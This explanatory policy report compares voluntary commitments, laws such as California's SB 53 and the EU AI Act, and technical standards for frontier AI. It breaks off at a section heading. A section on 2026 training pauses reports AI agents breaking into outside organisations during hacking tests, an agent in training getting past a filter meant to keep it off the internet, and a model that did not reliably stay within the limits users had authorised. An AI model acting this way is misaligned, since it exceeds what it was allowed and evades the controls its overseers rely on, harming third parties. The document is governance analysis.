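# Voluntary guardrails, accountability rules and shared technical standards for frontier AI, and what each can guarantee

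## What the three policy tools are and what a guarantee would mean

Companies and governments use three kinds of policy tool to try to limit the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A *voluntary guardrail* is a limit or safety practice that a company promises to observe without a law requiring it. An *accountability rule* is a legal duty, backed by an authority or court that can demand answers and impose a penalty or damages. A *technical standard* is an agreed written specification of a process, test method or level of performance that somebody can use to check conformity.

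The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, covers AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks, AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and scenarios in which a system operates outside anyone's control. Criminals already use AI, but the evidence for some of the graver dangers consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. Much of the argument over which policy tool to use depends on how people weigh those two risks.

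### The basic terms

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same model may summarise a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and by whether others can integrate it into a variety of further systems. California's lawmakers use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing.

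A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so which models qualify keeps changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counted OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the frontier models of March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken both. The European Commission likewise ties "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm, to the most advanced models at any given time and to others with an equivalent impact.

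A category that keeps changing is hard to write into law, because companies need to know whether a duty applies to them. Legislators therefore usually set a threshold based on the computation used in training. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including the computation a developer uses for later modifications. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Computation is only a stand-in for capability. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether its definitions need changing.

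The *developer* is the company that trains the model. In EU law, the "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The developer and the provider are usually the same company.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published document setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, voluntary schemes and other frameworks up to June 2026. All nine called for such a document.

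An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Testers might give it exam questions or ask it to break into a computer they have set up for the test. In adversarial testing, they try to make it misbehave. Developers do much of this testing on their own models, as the newspaper Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*.

An *audit* is an outsider's check on whether the developer did what a promise, a law or a standard requires. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, says an outsider should do this because managers should not be the only people judging whether their own controls work. Evaluations and audits are easy to confuse because the same firm may do both. For example, a laboratory might measure a model's hacking skill, which is an evaluation, and also inspect company records to see whether the developer ran the tests it had promised,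 which is an audit.

### Who writes the content, and what follows a breach

The three tools differ in who decides what each one requires and what happens to a developer that doesn't comply.

Developers set voluntary guardrails themselves, alone or together, and the law attaches no penalty to a breach, though a company that breaks its word may lose customers, staff or goodwill. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a voluntary guardrail. According to the National Law Review, it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Critics worry most that companies can easily withdraw such promises. Damina Satija of Amnesty International told a panel convened by MIT Sloan Management Review for *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable* that producers can roll back nonbinding principles "with zero accountability".

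An accountability rule is set by a legislature or by a regulator acting under its authority. Breaking it can lead to an investigation, a fine, an order or a claim for damages.

A committee, typically of engineers, company representatives and academics, decides the content of a technical standard. *Electropedia* (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, reproduces the international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A breach has no fixed consequence. A certifying body may refuse a certificate, a customer may cancel a contract, or, where a law refers to the standard, the company may find it harder to prove that it complied with that law.

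In practice the tools overlap, most clearly in California. Under SB 53, a large developer, meaning one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer chooses most of the content, but if it departs from the framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature noted in the act that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so the law added a penalty to an existing voluntary guardrail. The developer can still revise its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

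In Europe, a technical standard written by a committee of experts can have legal weight even though no parliament voted on it. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has requested from the official standards bodies. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a provider of the most advanced models that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities must prove that the company does not conform. This is so far only a possibility for frontier models, because the harmonised standards that the Commission describes as in preparation cover "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act. In the meantime, providers of frontier models can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the code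 brings no such presumption.

One document can belong to all three categories. The framework that California requires must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so it is at once a company's promise, a legal duty and a way to apply technical standards. Calling a measure "voluntary" or "mandatory" is therefore of little use unless it is clear which part of the measure the word describes.

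### Five questions to ask of any tool

The same five questions apply to a promise, a statute and a standard:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. To what, exactly, does it bind them?
3. Who can see a breach?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Does compliance make harm less likely?

A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. On scope, a promise binds only the companies that make it, while a statute can also bind companies that would never have volunteered. But California's statute uses a revenue test to exempt smaller firms from its heaviest duties, even though the legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

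Exactness matters because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague duty. Nobody can say at what point a company's controls stop being "robust". SB 53 requires a developer to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. The act uses this term for certain grave events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. An official can easily check whether a developer met the deadline, although people may still disagree about whether an event qualifies.

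Whether outsiders can detect a breach depends on the duty. Anyone can see that a framework is missing from a company's website, but outsiders can't see that the company skipped a test unless an employee speaks up or an auditor has access to the records. Some information goes only to officials. For example, large Californian developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the act exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

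The consequences of a breach are the easiest of the five to look up, but they are also the easiest to overrate, because a large maximum fine has little effect if no one can detect the violation.

The hardest question is whether compliance reduces harm, and high compliance rates do not answer it. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. A company that already followed the practice can obey such a law without changing anything. Full compliance might therefore not reduce risk at all, although the law might still stop the company from abandoning the practice later or make a laggard catch up with its competitors.

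### Disclosure, conduct and outcome

"Guarantee" can mean three different things. A guarantee of *disclosure* means that certain information will reach the public or an authority. A guarantee of *conduct* means that the developer will do a specified thing. A guarantee of *outcome* means that serious harm will not occur.

People often assume that a law or promise guarantees an outcome when it guarantees only other things. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, namely death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But in AGORA's text of the act, developers face penalties for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from their own framework, not for causing a catastrophe. A developer could cause one without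 breaking any duty under the act, though the act leaves duties under other laws in place.

Consider a developer that promises to "test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release".

Disclosure is the part that outsiders can check most easily. The developer publishes a report describing its tests and their results. SB 53 requires a version of this from large developers. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Readers can learn from these disclosures what a company claims to have done, but not whether it did it.

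Conduct requires that the test really took place, on the model the company released and before its release. To confirm this, someone needs access to logs, staff and probably the model itself. Even then, the promise doesn't specify how thorough the test must be. Ten easy exercises in an afternoon would count, and so would a month of work by professional hackers. The promise also sets no threshold and no consequence, so a developer could discover that its model breaks into well-defended networks, release it the next morning, and still have kept its word. And because the promise only requires testing before release, it doesn't cover the company's internal use of the model in the months before the public sees it.

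An outcome guarantee would mean that the model will not cause serious harm through a cyberattack. Honest, competent testing cannot guarantee that alone. Testers may miss a capability, since results before deployment do not reliably predict risk afterwards. Even if they find it and the company adds safeguards, a determined user may get around them. Thieves might also steal the model and run it without safeguards.

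A developer might also skip the test, release the model and see no harm follow. Whether an incident occurs is therefore poor evidence of whether the company kept its promises.

### Why outcomes are harder to guarantee than for a bridge or a drug

No industry guarantees outcomes absolutely. Bridges occasionally fall, and approved medicines injure some patients. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial adverse outcome. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A realistic outcome guarantee would likewise be that harm of a given severity has less than a given probability over a given period. Engineers and drug regulators can often support such a claim, but developers of frontier models mostly cannot, for reasons that have little to do with their honesty.

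A developer trains a model and then finds out what it can do, whereas an engineer calculates what load a bridge will bear before it is built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes capabilities that sometimes emerge unpredictably, in models whose inner workings remain poorly understood. Capabilities can also improve after the initial training, and many recent gains have come from techniques developers apply at that stage and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a later configuration may be able to do more.

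Guarantees are also difficult because a general-purpose model has no single stated use, whereas a drug trial measures the effect of a stated dose on patients with a stated condition. The skill that lets a model write working software also helps it write malware, and users can sometimes obtain a forbidden answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

Experts disagree about how far a developer should answer for what others do with its model. In MIT Sloan Management Review's 2025 panel, 73% of the experts agreed that companies can be held accountable for their conduct in *developing* their products. They agreed less about accountability for outcomes. Amit Shah, the founder of an AI company, argued that a carmaker cannot answer for every reckless driver. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank used the same comparison to argue that manufacturers must still meet safety standards,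 even though distributors and drivers have duties of their own. Both are right about cars, where regulators know fairly well which features of a vehicle make a crash deadly. There is little comparable knowledge about AI models, and Bommasani and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous science of evaluation.

Finally, a company can usually recall a dangerous product, such as a contaminated batch of tablets. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can similarly restrict it or switch it off, although it cannot undo harm already done. Some developers instead publish the model's *weights*, the numerical values that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run the model. No one can recall those copies, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot monitor how people use them. If someone later discovers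 a dangerous capability, a fine may punish the developer and a new standard may improve its next model, but neither will stop the existing copies from working.

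## Voluntary guardrails and whether developers keep them

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made joint promises at the White House, at a summit in Seoul, and at the White House again. Many have also published their own safety frameworks. None of the three joint texts sets a penalty for breaking it.

### What the developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the original fact sheet. The companies said they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, share what they learned about risks with governments, researchers and one another, and protect unreleased model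 weights from hackers and their own staff. They would help outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. They would also prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments specifies a test result that would stop a release. Their scope was also narrow. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July text as covering only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples of that frontier. Under a literal reading, the commitments would not cover a new model roughly as powerful as GPT-4. The September version closed part of this gap by comparing each new model with the same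 company's previous best.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The sixteen original signatories included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set *thresholds*, levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and explain what the company would do if it reached one. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also includes a promise to stop. Signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no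 safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

That is a real promise about conduct, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Signatories may also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. A company can therefore set a high threshold, or raise it when a model comes near, and still comply.

The deadline for publishing frameworks seems to have had an effect. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from the French summit in February 2025, lists new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, an update from Google DeepMind and a progress report from OpenAI. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, so at least eight of the sixteen original signatories had published something. The companies had promised a document by a set date, and anyone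 could check their websites for it. This is the best case for saying that a joint promise changed what developers did, though the change was in what they disclosed.

The newest of the joint texts by these developers is American. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump told federal agencies the same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) The signatories, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company undertook to:

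1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways";
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
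4. designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems get fixed.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at the greatest length. Its excerpts also include a promise to meet and establish standards and best practices, and a remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The four points describe in some detail who should oversee whom inside a company, but they set no threshold, contain no promise to stop, and do not require anyone to publish an audit.

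Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did attend the White House meeting.

Two months later, on 3 December, officials met the six companies and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could be in place for a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance.

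Some defenders of the accord like that it is loose. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that outside auditors may find a faulty process before it harms anyone, and that letting companies choose their auditor avoids the usual problems of government licensing. After an accident, courts could also more easily tell whether a company was reckless or had honestly missed a risk. But Cato also asks who decides whether controls are "robust", and what happens when a new company reaches the frontier without having signed. Business Standard notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a common testing method. Each company also hires its own auditor, which strains the auditor's independence.

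The table sets out who checks each promise and what a breach costs.

| Text | Who made it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | No one; the text created no way to monitor compliance | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations at first | No one in particular; each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | No penalty; the company should explain changes of approach in public |
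| Companies' own safety frameworks | One company each | The company's staff and any reviewers it brings in | Nothing under most frameworks; in California, up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | No stated penalty; Trump called it "morally binding" |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that breaks a public promise, but neither White House text gives it that task.

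On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attending. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, quotes the principle that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Nobody could audit a company against that sentence, and the newspaper reports that the guidelines are not meant to shape future regulation.

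### How the 2023 promises fared

Wang and colleagues made the fullest attempt to find out whether companies kept such promises, looking at the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company describes cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

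The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving 480 scores in total. They searched each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and other publications up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks and journalism so that each company could control its score through what it chose to publish. Two authors scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

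The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the authors suspect that the promises were already a better fit for the first group's business.

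Companies scored lowest on model-weight security, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits its company scores: eleven zeros, three companies at two thirds, and two that must have scored one third.) This low score is worrying, given what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it is also the hardest to interpret.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had done what it promised. The method cannot distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on reporting capabilities and limitations, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent defences around its model weights has good reason not to describe them to potential attackers. Some zeros arise because several signatories mostly build products on other companies'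 models and have few weights of their own to protect.

Secrecy doesn't explain everything, though. At least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators with public evidence, so companies can evidently disclose some information without giving away their defences. Eight companies also scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Secrecy is an unlikely reason for that, because a company that offers rewards for such reports normally wants people to know about the rewards.

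High scores can be misleading too. The commitment on watermarking and similar marks scored highest, at 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would want to do that anyway to sell the models.

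The 53% measures how much of what they promised the companies visibly did. It isn't a compliance rate, and it can't show the promises' effect, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* raised the same doubt after the November 2024 election, when it asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments under a new president. Only some said explicitly that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft, two of the highest scorers, declined to comment.

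*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the frameworks that followed Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Non-disclosure less easily excuses a low score here, because the study assessed the published documents themselves. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Most frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear capability level at which development would pause. The missing pause level matters more for judging whether companies kept their promises, because the Seoul text asked for thresholds and a commitment to stop. However, the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't in itself show a broken promise.

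### Why competition might erode promises

Wildeford describes the standard worry about voluntary commitments as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Suppose developers A and B each promise to hold back a new model until its safeguards are finished. The invented numbers below represent each company's profit over the following year.

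| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| **A breaks its promise** | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If A expects B to keep its promise to wait, A gets 10 by breaking its own promise and 8 by keeping it. If A expects B to break its promise, A gets 4 by doing the same and only 2 by waiting. A does better by breaking its promise in both cases, and B reasons the same way. Both therefore get 4, although each would have got 8 if both had waited. This can happen even when both companies sincerely want the safeguards, because each may refuse to be the only one that waits.

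The conclusion depends on the numbers. In this example a company gains 2 by breaking its promise, whatever its rival does, so keeping the promise is the better choice if breaking it would bring an expected loss of more than 2. That loss could come from a fine, a big customer leaving, good engineers resigning, or an accident that the safeguards would have prevented.

Repetition can also make it worthwhile to keep a promise. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and each will keep its promise only until the other breaks one. A company that breaks its promise earns 10 instead of 8 this year, but 4 instead of 8 in every later year. If *d* is the value today of one unit of profit next year, keeping the promise is worth 8/(1 − *d*) in total and breaking it is worth 10 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is worth more whenever *d* exceeds one third, and for most businesses *d* would be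 well above that.

But that better result depends on two conditions that frontier AI may not meet. The rival has to notice the breach, and much of what a developer promises to do happens where rivals can't see it. The companies also have to expect more rounds. If an executive believes that whoever leads in the next year or two will lead permanently, later losses matter little and the one-year table applies.

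The argument implies that promises will erode where a breach is hard to see, where rivals have promised less, and where the leader expects to keep its lead, but will hold where the company itself would bear the losses from a failure.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

The clearest case of erosion is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained an unusually strong promise. The policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the policy's central commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording,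 which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. The company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, in a statement that Firstpost, an Indian news site, took from Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the table above, Anthropic had concluded that its rival would not wait, and it declined to accept the payoff of 2.

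People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always been open to revision. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Karnofsky granted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless.

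Anthropic changed its policy publicly and gave reasons, rather than secretly training a model the policy forbade. That keeps it close to the letter of the Seoul commitments, which allow a company's approach to evolve if the company is open about it, although it is hard to reconcile with their promise not to develop a model at all when safeguards fall short. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and if the company can withdraw the pledge at that point, it has given outsiders much less assurance than the word "commit" suggests. SB 53 would not have preserved the pledge either, since it also allows revisions that the developer explains publicly.

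Anthropic's stated reason fits the competition argument closely, but it does not prove the company's motive. A company would rather blame competitors and absent regulators than admit that it found its commitment too burdensome. Google's earlier promise also fits the argument. In 2018, after staff protests over a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and it dropped the promise in early 2025. Wildeford says that Google, too, cited competition, along with a more complicated geopolitical landscape.

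Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) did add a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular risk reports, a procedure for external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company moved from promising to stop towards promising to explain, and outsiders can check explanations more easily. They also have to keep up with frequent revisions. The changelog in version 3.4 lists nine versions in under three years, four of them between April and July 2026.

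GovAI says the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Wildeford hopes for this kind of progression from voluntary practice to regulation, as in aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built on them. A promise can then matter even if the developer later withdraws it, provided a legislature has already put the useful part into law.

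### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two of the leading developers each held back a valuable model when nobody forced them to, so competition does not always override voluntary restraint.

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). *Path to Astra* (September 2026), from OpenAI, adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during separate tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security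 efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September 2026, after an agent in training got past the filter meant to keep it off the open internet on the 20th. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that the company stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised.

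These are serious counterexamples to the simple story that every company races regardless of the danger, because shelving a flagship model weeks before its release costs money and lets rivals catch up.

The payoff example can explain the pause, because the costs had changed. By September, a further accident would have meant lawsuits, a hostile Congress and nervous customers for the company whose model caused it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reported for the privacy association IAPP in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If an expected cost of that size is added to the breaking row of the table, a company does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. On this reading, the developers paused out of self-interest, and their published promises had little influence on the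 decision.

The order of events suggests that developers paused more out of self-interest than because of their promises. Most of the pauses came after a breach, whereas a good promise would have stopped work before one. Duball also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI gave way to competition in the spring but resisted it in the autumn, when its rivals were much the same. The main difference was that it had seen the consequences of an accident. The promises may still have helped, because a company that has written down dangerous capabilities and tests for them is more likely to notice trouble, and its safety staff can point to the document when they ask for a delay. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example, since OpenAI shelved it over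 test results before any public release.

The pauses were also short, and each company alone decided what to pause and when it had done enough to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it shelved, on 3 September, six days after it ended the August hold. Most of what outsiders know about the training pauses comes from the companies themselves.

A joint promise to slow down would address the risk that one developer slows down while its rivals do not, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to pace itself. But competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals. In its briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs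 have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### What happened in other industries

The evidence on voluntary promises in frontier AI covers three years and about a dozen companies. Other industries have made such promises for longer, and researchers have compared firms that joined a scheme with firms that did not.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association set up after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak ruined the industry's reputation. Members pledged to follow codes of good environmental and safety practice. During the study period, no outsider verified that they did, and the association did not punish those that fell short. King and Lenox used the government's register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared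 each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members' plants cleaned up no faster than those of non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. A company could enjoy the programme's good name without doing the work because other members could not punish it.

Companies in the study chose whether to join, and those that polluted more were more likely to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data do not capture. The study also measured emissions rather than accidents, and accidents matter more for the comparison with AI. Even so, the resemblance to the 2023 White House commitments is uncomfortable, because in both cases an industry under public pressure adopted broad principles and nobody was assigned to check compliance. Wang and colleagues' scores would be much the same whether such opportunism was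 common or rare.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel asked when such promises change conduct. They followed a sample of American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to policing themselves, under a scheme that offered lower penalties in return. They looked at whether these plants went on to comply better.

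Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. This may be because plants that commit under threat mainly want to remove the threat. Plants with a poor compliance record were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

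Short and Toffel's findings apply only roughly to frontier AI, because an air-pollution inspector knows what to measure and someone examining a frontier model often doesn't. They still suggest mixed prospects for the 2026 accord. The six companies signed while the president opposed new AI legislation, so they were not acting under an explicit threat from him, which on this evidence should make them more likely to keep their commitments. But close surveillance by a regulator is largely missing, since the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and no federal inspector sees what they find.

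## Accountability rules in the European Union

In the European Union, the companies that signed the White House accord also answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, the office can demand their documents, inspect their models and fine them.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

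### What providers must do

Article 53 of the Act applies to every general-purpose model and mostly requires disclosure. The provider must write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give information to *downstream providers*, the companies that build products on its model, so that they understand it. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, which is the only one of these disclosures that has to be public.

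Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, conduct adversarial testing, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*).

The Commission presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the EU rules cover more models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

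Open models get a partial exemption. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, it doesn't have to write the documentation for the AI Office or for downstream providers. The reasoning is that anyone can already examine the model. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

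| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
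| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protection against theft and misuse | No | No | Yes |

The duty to "mitigate" systemic risk matters most for preventing harm, but it is also the vaguest, because the Act doesn't state how much risk may remain when a company releases its model.

### The code of practice

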